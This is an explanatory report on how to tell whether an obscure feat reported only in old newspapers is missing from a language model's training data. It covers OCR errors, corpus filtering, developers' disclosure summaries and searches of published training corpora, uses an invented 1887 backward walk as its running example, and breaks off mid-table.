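# Whether an obscure achievement can be absent from a language model's training data, and how to test it

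## What it means for a feat to be missing from a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, called its training corpus, and absorbs many of the facts stated there. People therefore ask such models factual questions, such as who won a race or who first crossed a desert on foot. The answers are usually right for famous achievements, but for obscure ones the model often gives a wrong name or replies that it has no information. Neither response shows the cause. The corpus may have contained nothing about the achievement, or it may have contained a report that left no usable trace in the model. The model may also have stored the fact but not produced it in response to that question.

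The hardest cases are newspaper-only feats, which are achievements whose only known written record is in old newspapers. We can safely assume that a modern training corpus mentions the first ascent of Everest, but not whether it mentions a walking match that one provincial weekly reported in the nineteenth century.

### How a model holds facts

Before training begins, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and about 0.7 for a probability of one half. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions,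 each by a tiny amount in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training use much smaller collections, such as sample conversations, to shape how the model answers questions and when it declines to. The training corpus includes the text from all of these stages.

Training produces a file of weights, which has no index and cannot be searched for a surname the way an archive can. A sentence that occurs once in training changes a vast number of weights very slightly, and every later sentence changes the same weights again. Some passages affect the weights enough that the model can reproduce them word for word, but most only contribute to general patterns.

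Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights alone, with search and other tools switched off. This restriction matters because many chat products now search the web before they answer. If a model finds a walker's name in an online newspaper archive, the result does not show whether the name was in its training data.

### A walk in 1887

In an invented example set in 1887, a baker named Thomas Hale walks 40 miles backwards in under 12 hours. One weekly newspaper reports the walk, three others reprint the report, and nobody writes about it again.

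Hale is fictional, but his walk resembles reported feats from the nineteenth century. In *Walking Backwards Around the World*, the running historian Davy Crockett describes John Townsend, who in 1822 walked 38 miles backwards in 12 hours on three successive days, and mentions several rival "champion" backward walkers of the 1870s and 1880s. A 1914 New Zealand newspaper, digitised in the National Library of New Zealand's online Papers Past collection, recalled a pedestrian named Lloyd who in 1826 undertook to walk 30 miles backwards in nine hours and finished with fourteen minutes to spare. Townsend's walk, at least, is no longer recorded only in newspapers, because Crockett's page describes it on the open web.

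Real reports of obscure feats vary a good deal. In October 1875 the *Waikato Times* published a very long article, *Great Pedestrian Feat in Waikato*, now on Papers Past, about a schoolmaster called Danvers who had walked 112 miles in 48 hours carrying 56 pounds. It covers his naval career, his boots and the lead in his knapsack, and puts his finish a quarter of a minute inside the limit by the referee's watch. The reporter had checked every reference work he could find and found no equal. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into machine-readable text, produced the searchable version, in which Danvers completes "40 diles" by Friday morning.

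Five weeks later another man tried to match Danvers and gave up after little more than half the distance. The OCR text of a report on that attempt, *The Pedestrian Feat* on Papers Past, gives the second man's surname as Keuearney, Kenearney and KenMrney, and Danvers's load of 56 lbs as "561bs".

Hale's weekly would more likely have printed something about as long as the Otago Witness' *Pedestrianism*, a 237-word column item from September 1875. It reports that two bricklayers' labourers, Robert Bird and George Bedford, each walked 20 miles carrying a hod of twelve bricks. Bird, who took stimulants, finished in seven hours and five minutes, a quarter of an hour behind Bedford, who drank only tea. The OCR preserved both names, although it turned "Both men were" into "Hnth mouwere". The Manawatu Herald's *Latest*, from December 1879, covers a women's contest in Sydney in 21 words. It gives the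 winner's distance, 70 miles, but not her name, so no model could learn who she was from that item, even if the scan were perfect.

### Where the fact can drop out

Hale's name could be lost at several points between the printed page and a model's answer. Somebody must first have kept a copy of one of the four newspapers and scanned it. OCR may then have turned "Hale" into "Hule" or "Halo". A misread surname is usually harder to correct from context than a misread word like "miles", because almost any string of letters could be somebody's name.

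Next, the text has to get into a corpus. The programs that gather web pages for training may never reach the archive's pages, or the archive may block them. If they collect the report, the developer's quality filters may discard it, because a page full of strings like "Hnth mouwere" looks like junk. Filters that remove duplicates may also reduce the original and its three reprints to a single copy.

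Suppose one readable copy survives all this. Training then gives the model one exposure, meaning one occurrence of a text that states the fact, which may change the weights too little for the model to learn the name. Or the model may learn the name but produce it only in a narrow context. Given the opening lines of the newspaper report, it supplies "Hale", but when asked who walked 40 miles backwards in 1887, it gives a wrong answer. Completing the report shows encoding, which means the fact is in the weights, while answering the plain question requires recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into a measurement.

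A model can also learn to recall a fact and later lose that ability. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on made-up facts, then trained them further on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the made-up facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them when asked declined more slowly.

The name can also be lost at the final stage, because developers train models to decline some questions, such as those where an answer would be little better than a guess or would concern a private person. A model may therefore reply that it has no information about a walker even though it would have produced the walker's name under a different instruction.

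A feat can be "missing" from a model because the report was not in the training corpus, because the model did not learn the fact, or because it cannot recall it. It helps to test these possibilities separately. A corpus can also contain a report but not, strictly, the fact, as when it records the backward walk of "Thomas Halo". Outsiders usually can't determine whether a report was in the corpus by looking, because developers disclose little about their data. Davidson and colleagues note that even released corpora are so large that a model's exposure to any particular fact is nearly impossible to estimate.

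### The same problem in human memory

Psychologists studied a version of this question decades before language models existed. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished available memories, which are present in storage, from accessible ones, which can be retrieved under the conditions of the moment. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed 929 students' results. Each word, or small group of words, followed the name of its category, so "cow" and "rat" came after "four-footed animals". Half the students in each class then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half used booklets that listed the category names.

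On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words, and students without them recalled about 16. Both groups had heard the same recording under the same conditions, so the unaided students must have had many of the words they left out stored in memory. When these students received the category names on a second test, their scores rose on eight of the nine lists.

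A student who sees "weapons" might guess "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how often this would happen from norms for the words that people freely associate with each category. On the list with the smallest reliable gain, guessing could account for about 0.16 of a word, while the actual gain was 1.7 words. They were also wary of relying on recognition tests, in which people pick the right item from several, because these tests supply the item that recall has to produce.

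Accessibility also changes from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words and tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words all three times.

The Toronto result depended on knowing exactly what every student had heard. Somebody who questions a commercial model about Thomas Hale doesn't know what it was trained on, so they can infer less from a hint that fails. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory*, a paper on word-finding and its disorders, treats a helpful cue as a sign of blocked access, and a useless one as a sign that the person has lost the knowledge or never acquired it. A clinician can often set aside the last possibility when a patient once had an ordinary vocabulary, but whether the model ever learned about Hale is the main thing in doubt.

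Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over how to tell whether a patient with brain damage has lost knowledge or just can't access it. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) restated the signs of loss they had proposed in 1979. A patient who has lost knowledge fails on the same items every time, loses detail before general category (still recognizing a camel as an animal, but not as a camel), and does much worse with rare words than with common ones. If access is blocked, success should vary between attempts and improve with cues.

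One of Warrington and Shallice's patients, a 23-year-old student known as J.B.R., was recovering from a brain infection. He tried to identify 40 drawings, mostly of inanimate objects, twice in one day. He scored 68 per cent both times, largely on the same drawings, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.61 out of a possible 0.71. But his success with a drawing did not reliably predict his success with the same object's spoken name, and the coefficient for that comparison was only 0.26. Warrington and Shallice inferred that people have separate visual and verbal stores of knowledge and that the illness had damaged both of his.

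That inference shows how much the criteria depend on theory. J.B.R.'s results look like two separate losses if there are two stores, but if there is only one, an object that he could identify from a picture but not from its name must still be in it, and the problem lies in reaching it from the word. Rapp and Caramazza argued more generally in 1993 that the signs of lost and blocked knowledge have no meaning without a theory of how the mind stores things, and that the reported evidence was far from compelling anyway. They allowed that the distinction could still prove useful. A later study of patients, *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, traces the sharp distinction between storage and retrieval to an analogy with digital computers, and describes it as less clear when memory is viewed as a network.

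Clinicians have nonetheless kept the distinction between lost and inaccessible knowledge. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, contrast the progressive loss of concepts in semantic dementia with the access problems of some stroke patients. *The semantic storage loss score* checks whether a patient who cannot name a pictured ostrich still cannot after hearing the word's first sounds, and also fails to match the word to the picture.

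The objection has some force for language models, because the same weights both store an association and retrieve it. Suppose a model always completes "Thomas Hale, a baker, walked" with the right feat but never names Hale when given the feat. We could describe this as one stored fact that the model can't retrieve in the second direction, or as two associations, only one of which training built. Repeated questions can't settle which description is right, so this report defines encoding by behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it can complete the fact in a context like the one it was trained on, however it stores the fact internally.

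### What right and wrong answers show

If a model with its tools off names Thomas Hale as the man who walked 40 miles backwards in 1887, its weights almost certainly hold the fact, because there are far too many possible names for a lucky guess to be likely. This reasoning only works if the answer is hard to guess and the question doesn't give it away. A model with no trace of Hale would be right about half the time if asked whether the walk took more or less than 12 hours.

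A model that correctly names Townsend may have learned the name from Crockett's web page and not from any newspaper of the 1820s, so a correct answer doesn't establish the source. If only newspapers reported a feat, a correct answer is stronger evidence that the model learned of it from a newspaper, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search for other accounts was.

Suppose the model answers "John Townsend" to the question about 1887. This error is equally consistent with several causes. Perhaps nobody scanned the newspaper, OCR garbled the surname, or a filter removed the report. The report may also have appeared only once in training and left too weak a trace, or the model may have stored the name but failed to retrieve it from this wording. "I don't know" could have any of the same causes, or training may have made the model prone to declining. Either failure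 is evidence that the fact isn't stored only to the extent that a model that had stored it would have given it when asked. For a fact reported in only four small newspaper items, that evidence may be very weak.

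## Which old newspapers could have reached a training corpus

A model's failure to name Thomas Hale means little until we know how likely a report of his walk was to reach the training corpus. Public records show which newspapers libraries have scanned and how good the resulting text is, but they are much less clear about which of that text developers have used.

### The digitised collections

The Library of Congress runs Chronicling America, the main public collection of old American newspapers, and offers its OCR text for bulk download. Langlais combined the downloads into one dataset, *US Public Domain Newspapers*, intended partly for training language models. In January 2024 it held 98.7 billion words printed between 1690 and 1963. The nearly 21 million "editions" Langlais counts are probably pages, because they average about 4,700 words each, which is closer to a page than to a whole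 newspaper. *American Stories* (Dell, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) also puts the same collection at nearly 20 million page scans.

For *American Stories*, Dell and colleagues transcribed the scans again, producing 438 million articles with a total of 65.6 billion tokens. Langlais estimates that the dataset keeps about 20 per cent of the original material. The share looks more like half if we assume about 1.25 tokens to an English word, but either way a lot is missing, some of it deliberately. Dell and colleagues did not transcribe foreign-language papers, advertisements or tables, which they say include sporting rosters. If a newspaper printed the result of a walking match only in a table, the walkers' names are not in *American Stories*.

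*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection from Boston Public Library and Harvard Law School Library, with 16.3 billion tokens extracted from 1,473,635 scans of newspapers published between 1795 and 1930. The collection stops at 1930 because anything published before 1931 is out of copyright in the United States. Some of the catalogue data came from the Library of Congress, so the Boston collection may overlap with Chronicling America, and adding the two totals could count some pages twice.

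Other countries have their own collections, such as New Zealand's Papers Past and the French national library's Gallica. Researchers have also used specialist sets. *Reading the unreadable* (Bourne, 2024) uses about 84,000 pages from six nineteenth-century British periodicals. *Southern Newswire Corpus* (McRae, 2025) uses about 10 million pages from newspapers in the American South, dated 1960 to 1975.

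None of these projects estimates how much of the surviving press has never been scanned. Cargnelutti and colleagues hope to unlock "tens of millions" of newspaper scans, but those pages already exist as images. McRae says some newspapers and periods remain undigitised but doesn't count them. The libraries that own the physical copies may not know either. Oxford's main library has about 14 million printed items, and the Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* includes an audit of how many are suitable for scanning.

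An overall percentage would be of limited use for a single feat. Hale's case depends on whether anyone has scanned the 1887 issues of four particular newspapers. Digital archives usually list their holdings by title and date, so a researcher can look for those issues. If no archive has them, the report is unlikely to be in a training corpus, though a private project could still have scanned them.

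### How a page becomes text

Digitisation starts with a photograph, either of the newspaper or of an older microfilm copy. Software then finds the blocks of print on the page, reads the characters in each block, and puts the blocks in order. Each of these steps can damage the text of a short report.

The first difficulty is the layout. A nineteenth-century page may have seven or eight narrow columns with only a thin line between them. If the software misses the line, it reads straight across, so half a sentence about Hale runs into half a sentence about the price of coal. Even if every word is correct, the fact may be lost because nothing connects Hale's name to the walk. Dell and colleagues found that the Library of Congress text often scrambles articles, headlines and advertisements together in this way. The periodicals that Bourne studied had a similar problem. The boxes that the original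 project had drawn around blocks of print often missed parts of the page, overlapped, or crossed several columns.

Newer systems find the blocks before they read anything. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small image model on 1,020 pages with hand-checked boxes, and on test pages it found 91 per cent of the blocks that people had marked. It was less successful at ordering them, with 72 per cent in exactly the right position on an average page. Mistakes in the order would matter a good deal for a long article like the one about Danvers, but less for Hale's story, which probably fits in one block.

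A block can also be too faint or smudged to read. Dell and colleagues classified 26 million of their 438 million articles, about 6 per cent, as illegible and did not transcribe them. They did transcribe another 77 million that they classified as borderline. Illegibility varies with place and period, so a report of a feat is less likely to have been transcribed if the town's newspaper survives only on bad microfilm.

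The next problem is reading the characters. The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate, the number of single-character corrections the text needs divided by the length of the correct version. Dell and colleagues measured this on lines of print from different decades. Their own system, which is better than most, had an error rate of 8.9 per cent for the 1850s and 1.8 per cent for the 1910s.

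Even these seemingly low error rates can garble a name, because every letter has to be right. If each character has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, a name of *n* letters survives intact with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. "Thomas Hale" has ten letters, so the full name survives 39 per cent of the time at an error rate of 8.9 per cent, and 83 per cent of the time at 1.8 per cent. For the surname alone, the figures are 69 and 93 per cent. In practice, errors cluster in damaged patches rather than occurring independently, and many involve only commas and full stops. The formula therefore underestimates the odds for a name on a clean page and overestimates them for a name in a smudge.

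Automatic correction helps with ordinary words but can introduce errors into names. When Dell and colleagues ran a spellchecker over their text, the error rate fell from 5.1 to 4.4 per cent overall but rose slightly in headlines, probably because headlines contain more proper nouns.

Models that read images and produce fluent text can now transcribe old newspapers more accurately. Bourne used one called Pixtral 12B and got a median error rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the next best method's. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a smaller model of the same kind alongside Tesseract, a traditional OCR program. In one damaged advertisement, Tesseract transcribed "Storage-Rooms" as "Ste age Revs s", while the newer type of model transcribed it correctly.

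The model was in effect guessing the missing letters from context, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that this can introduce errors. Context is little help with a surname, and a wrong guess still looks like a real name. Where old OCR might turn "Hale" into "H^le", which a reader would recognise as damage, a newer system might produce "Thomas Hall", an error nobody would suspect without looking at the scan.

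### What quality filters do to old text

Developers commonly filter web text for quality by checking whether a document has a normal proportion of everyday words, whether it contains too many symbols or broken words, and how closely it resembles writing they consider good. Text from bad OCR fails all of these checks, regardless of what the original article said.

It is hard to say how often this happens to newspapers. Cargnelutti and colleagues report one relevant score, which compares the number of words in a text with the number of tokens needed to represent them. Garbled words break into many small tokens, which lowers the score. Across the Boston collection, Tesseract's text averaged 86.9 and the newer model's averaged 87.4, so a filter based on this score alone would treat the two versions much alike on average. It would catch badly scrambled passages but not a misspelt surname.

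Whether a filter judges whole pages or single articles may matter more. Library of Congress text comes a page at a time, and an item of 237 words, like the one about the two bricklayers' labourers, makes up about 5 per cent of a typical page, so its survival depends mostly on the rest of the page. A legible paragraph about Hale could be filtered out because it shared a page with a long list of shipping prices. Archives that divide pages into articles, as Papers Past does, give each report a better chance of being judged on its own.

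Dell and colleagues considered the Library of Congress text too poor to train a large language model to better understand the past. They suggested their own version could be used for this, but elsewhere in the paper they recommended against training generative models on it because old newspapers contain outdated and offensive language. Filters for harmful content can therefore remove a report that passed the quality filters. The dataset's licence still allows anyone to train generative models on it, and the paper does not show who has.

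### One report, many copies

Nineteenth-century editors filled space by copying from one another, and odd feats were typical of what they copied. Each reprint gives the report another chance to survive. Suppose all four newspapers with the Hale story have been scanned, at an error rate of 5 per cent. Each copy has about a 60 per cent chance of preserving the full name, and the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent if the errors are independent.

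Most articles did not spread like this. Dell and colleagues examined the front pages for one day, 1 March 1916, and found 113 articles that had been reproduced and 1,994 that appeared only once. The typical reproduced article had two copies. News agencies later made copying more systematic. In McRae's corpus, 9,571,254 printed agency articles came from 1,768,567 original dispatches, an average of 5.4 copies each. But agency dispatches from the 1960s are a poor guide to how widely a report of a provincial walking match was copied in 1887. The front pages of 1916 may be a poor guide too, since curiosities often ran inside the paper.

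Copies also differ. McRae notes that local editors often shortened agency stories, and an editor trying to save two lines could easily cut the name of an unknown baker while keeping the 40 miles. Only one or two of four reprints may therefore name the baker.

Filters that remove duplicates might not reduce the four copies to one, because software often fails to recognise reprints in old newspapers. Dell and colleagues compared two ways of grouping reprinted articles, scoring them on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with groups made by hand and 0 means no better than chance. A neural network trained for the task scored 75.1. A method that looks for shared runs of words scored 32.3, because OCR errors and editorial cuts break up the runs. Many deduplication programs also look for shared runs of words, so they may miss some reprints with bad OCR.

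### How developers get hold of newspapers

The simplest way for old newspaper text to enter a corpus is through a public dataset. Any developer can download the collections made by Langlais, by Dell and colleagues, or by the Boston and Harvard libraries. They don't need permission, and the download may leave no public record.

Newspaper text can also reach a training corpus through a general web crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies a large sample of web pages and publishes the copies for anyone to use. An open archive like Papers Past puts its OCR text on ordinary web pages, so a crawler can collect it if the site allows crawling and the crawler follows links deep enough into the archive. If an archive has millions of pages, a crawler may well collect only some of them.

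Paywalls do not always keep crawlers out. PPC Land reports that the journalist Alex Reisner, writing in The Atlantic in November 2025, found millions of articles from paywalled newspapers and magazines in Common Crawl's files. Some sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run code to hide it. Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it saves the full text. Common Crawl replied that it obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a site, and that it acts on publishers' removal requests. It added that it cannot edit its archive files after publishing them.

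This finding has limited relevance to Hale because it concerns modern news sites. Commercial databases of historical newspapers generally require a login and don't send the page to non-subscribers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI both say their crawlers do not access password-protected pages. If one of these databases holds the only scan of Hale's weekly, the report could probably have reached a corpus only through a deal between the model's developer and the database's owner.

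News publishers also fear that AI developers will take their articles from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, instead of from the original sites. Lozo (2026) reported in April that 241 sites were blocking the Wayback Machine. By May, 382 news sites were blocking it, most of them local or regional, according to heise's *Fighting AI training*. But Deck and Tameez (2026) had found no publisher that could confirm an AI company had taken its articles this way.

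These blocks apply to newspapers' current websites, not their Victorian issues. They could affect an old feat only if a local paper retells the story online in a "100 years ago" column, in which case the feat would no longer be newspaper-only.

Developers can also pay for scanning. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI gave $50 million in 2025 to a group of research institutions including Oxford. When OpenAI approached Boston Public Library, the library insisted that anything it digitised be available to everyone. The Boston newspaper release is open to all, and its funders included OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

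Oxford announced its partnership with OpenAI in March 2025 as a way to digitise texts for students and researchers. The public learned about the training use only in September 2026, when The Guardian reported, from internal documents, that OpenAI had put the digitised material into its training set. The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026) summarises the report and Oxford's response. The university denied having hidden this part of the arrangement, described the material as modest in scale and out of copyright, and planned to start publishing it online within a few months.

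There is no sign that this material included newspapers. The Bodleian's account of the project mentions about 125,000 images of nineteenth- and twentieth-century dissertations, 429,000 files of catalogue cards, thousands of books, and trials with microfilm. The library's storage facility also holds newspapers, but the account does not list them as scanned. Still, OpenAI had text in its training set that was not yet on the open web, so an online search that finds no trace of a report about Hale cannot prove that no model was trained on it.

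Norway chose a more open arrangement. On 10 August 2026, its National Library released language models trained partly on copyrighted text from Norwegian newspapers, and the government provided money to compensate the papers. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* ("First language models trained on Norwegian newspapers") describes this as the first time such text was used in both the main training and the later fine-tuning. Outsiders therefore know that the corpus included newspapers, but they can't tell from the announcement which issues it included.

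### What disclosure laws reveal

Two recent laws require developers to describe their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used. They must follow a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes this template as a "common minimal baseline". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, as Maynard explains, so some older models still have no summary.

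OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the template. Under large public datasets, it names only Common Crawl and describes the rest as "broad, multi-domain" datasets from third parties, including reference materials and scientific content. For the websites that OpenAI's own crawler visited, it lists types of site, such as legal and government resources, but no names. It also mentions partnerships that may give OpenAI access to non-public content "such as archives and metadata", but doesn't name any partners.

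A reader cannot tell from the summary whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the *Waikato Times* of 1875. The newspaper could have come in through Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler, an unnamed public dataset or a partner's archive, and the summary would read the same whichever route it took, or if it was never included. The size of the corpus makes it harder to tell, because even all 16.3 billion tokens of the Boston collection would be less than 0.2 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

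The Bodleian is a useful check on the summary for GPT-6 Astra, because we know from other evidence that OpenAI has used the library's material for training. The summary does not mention the Bodleian, and OpenAI entered "N/A" where the form asks for private datasets that are publicly known. We cannot tell from this whether the model was not trained on the Oxford scans or whether the general wording about partners covers them.

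Other leading developers are not much more informative. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI accountability group AIAL, has found 80 of these summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, as did OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. AIAL could not find summaries for 46 other models that seem to need one.

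California's AB 2013, *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (California Legislature, 2024), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets but does not define "high-level". OpenAI and Anthropic both published documents in response. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, complains that Anthropic's reads like the work of a chatbot and that the industry is not taking the law seriously. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the two documents. Anthropic's was more structured and gave more context, but neither company identified a specific dataset.

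### Would a full list be practicable?

The EU rules exist partly to help people with a legitimate interest in the data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example. Nobody holds the copyright to an 1887 newspaper, but historians would benefit from knowing whether a model was trained on it, as would researchers who want to find out what a model learned from its data. They need more detail than the present summaries contain, and AIAL's grades show that some developers can provide it. Pleias, a French company, received an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+.

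Those developers have an easier task, since they set out to use data they could talk about. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, a company with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have to list about 10 billion documents. Nobody could read the whole list, and a web address alone would not show what the page contained when the crawler visited. Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. xAI has challenged the California law on this ground and for vagueness, according to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had managed to comply, which suggests that the law doesn't force companies to reveal sensitive details. However, the two companies complied by revealing very little.

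The length of the list is a weaker objection than secrecy, because people can search a database without reading it, and some developers of open models already let the public search their training text. Secrecy applies least to old newspapers, which are out of copyright and available to competitors. In a few lines, a developer could name each historical collection it used, with the version, the date and the proportion left after filtering. A researcher could then tell whether Hale's report had any chance of being in the training data, though not whether it got through the filters.

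### Absence depends on the model and the date

Until developers disclose that much, a claim that a report is absent from "AI training data" is too broad to check. The claim has to be about a particular model, because corpora differ and keep changing. OpenAI's crawler collected data for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, and the company says none of the data is later than 6 August 2026. Cargnelutti and colleagues were still finishing their report on the Boston newspapers in August. GPT-6 Astra is therefore unlikely to have been trained on the finished dataset, although its training data could have included some of the same pages in an older, worse version. Any developer's next model could be trained on the whole dataset.

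A report can become available without anyone scanning a new page. The British periodicals in Bourne's study had been online for years with OCR so poor that the original attempt counted as a failure, and a new model then transcribed the same images. This is now cheap. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that processing all of their 1.5 million pages on rented computers would cost about $25,000. If Hale's weekly has already been scanned but its text is garbled, a new transcription could make his name readable in time for next year's models.

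Text can also leave a corpus when a publisher blocks a crawler or a developer adopts a stricter filter, but earlier copies can remain. PPC Land reports that many New York Times articles were still in Common Crawl's archives long after the newspaper asked for their removal in July 2023. A developer who downloaded the files earlier may also have kept them. A newspaper archive that now blocks crawlers could therefore still be the source of a new model's information about Hale.

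## Searching a published training corpus for the feat

A few developers publish the text they trained on, so anybody can search it for Thomas Hale. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, and the Pythia models were trained on a public collection called the Pile. With these models, a researcher can avoid most of the guesswork about archives, crawlers and filters. Finding the report in a search shows that it was in the corpus, but finding nothing is much less conclusive.

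### Finding a phrase among trillions of words

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long. The search engine infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by building a suffix array in advance, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it.

Their toy example is the string "aabaca". Reading from each letter to the end gives six suffixes, which sort like this:

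| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| aabaca | 1 |
| abaca | 2 |
| aca | 4 |
| baca | 3 |
| ca | 5 |

The right-hand column is the suffix array. To count "a", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. Four rows begin with "a", so it occurs four times. Only one row begins with "ac", and the number beside it shows that "ac" starts at the fourth letter. The program can count longer phrases the same way, because sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other.

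The program finds these rows by looking at the middle of the list, working out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeating this on that half. A list of 5 trillion entries needs only about 43 steps. The real index sorts tokens instead of letters. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took about two days to build and fills about 10 terabytes of disk, but counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

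The index can also retrieve the matching documents, often with their web addresses. For Hale, the documents matter more than the count, because many men have been named Thomas Hale and only the text shows whether the one it mentions walked backwards.

### Tracing a model's answer to its training text

A researcher can also search the same index for text from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a response from an OLMo model and finds the parts that appear word for word in its training data. If the model writes that Thomas Hale walked 40 miles backwards, the program starts from each token of that answer and finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus.

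Measuring that run takes only one search per token. In the toy table, a search for "acb" ends between "aca" and "baca". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours. "acb" shares its first two letters with "aca" but starts with a different letter from "baca", so the longest match is "ac".

The program then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the runs that are long or contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. Finally, it merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely they match the conversation. Finding the runs and fetching the documents takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

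If OLMoTrace matched the sentence about Hale to an 1887 newspaper, the match would show that the report was in the corpus, but not that the model had learned the fact from it. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. If the model answers "John Townsend", the tool has no text about Hale to match, so the researcher has to search the corpus directly.

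Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, wrote an open version of this tool and used it to search the roughly 6 trillion tokens of training data for the newer OLMo 3. They tested it with 360 passages copied from three training corpora, and it found all of them. But a match can also be trivial, since 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers already occurred in the OLMo 3 data. A search for "He walked all day" might well succeed even if nobody had reported Hale's walk.

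### What a count of zero means

An infini-gram count covers only exact matches, so it can miss a sentence because of a different comma, a curly quotation mark or a line break. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used these counts to evaluate membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training corpus. He took sentences from six famous novels that were certainly in the OLMo 2 corpus. In one sample, the index found 585 sentences but returned zero for another 49. Paragraphs of about 140 words typically returned zero, so he used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

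Searches for an exact phrase are likely to work less well on newspapers than on novels. A line in a narrow column may hold only about 40 characters, so if the archive's text keeps the original line breaks, any longer phrase will contain at least one. Some breaks split a word, as in "back-wards". The first word of a phrase can also prevent a match, because it may be tokenized differently after a space than after a quotation mark. Barmina and colleagues therefore searched for each of their sentences in both forms.

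Part of the training text may also be missing from the index. The index that Nik Khah used for OLMo 2 leaves out a short final stage of pretraining, the main phase of training. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists a fuller index for the finished 32-billion-weight model, with about 35 billion more tokens. These extra tokens are less than 1 per cent of the total, but Hale's report could be among them.

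Finding no matches in one corpus is also weak evidence about another. Nik Khah found that a sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo 2 corpus and about ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo 2 and fourteen times in the Pile. The correlation between the two corpora's rankings of 747 sentences was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order in both. If counts for widely copied fiction vary this much, we can't infer from a search of the Pile whether a commercial model's corpus contained a small newspaper item.

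Sometimes a search fails, and a program that ignores the error may record a zero. The *API Endpoint* page for infini-gram mini, a related service, advises users to retry failed requests because not every query is guaranteed to work. To catch such failures, Nik Khah began each batch with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if that search returned zero.

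The search for Hale needs a similar check, preferably with text from an old newspaper. A distinctive OCR error is ideal. If a search for "40 diles" found the *Waikato Times* report about Danvers, we would know that the index works and that the corpus contains at least some text from Papers Past. Finding no matches would be less informative, since a crawler could have missed that page and collected others.

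Finally, the corpus may contain the fact in other words. A later columnist might have written that a baker once covered "two score miles" in reverse. A French newspaper might have described *un boulanger* who walked 64 kilometres *à reculons*. A search for "40 miles backwards" would miss both passages, even though a model could learn about the walk from either one.

### How OCR errors hide a report

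Suppose the report begins "Thomas Hale, a baker, walked forty miles backwards on Monday", which has 60 characters including spaces. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the same calculation as for Hale's name gives a probability of 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6 per cent, that the whole sentence is intact, so an exact search would usually miss it. The table gives the chance that phrases of different lengths survive, again assuming independent errors. The highest error rate is the one Dell and colleagues measured for newspapers of the 1850s.

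| Length of phrase | 1% error rate | 5% error rate | 8.9% error rate |
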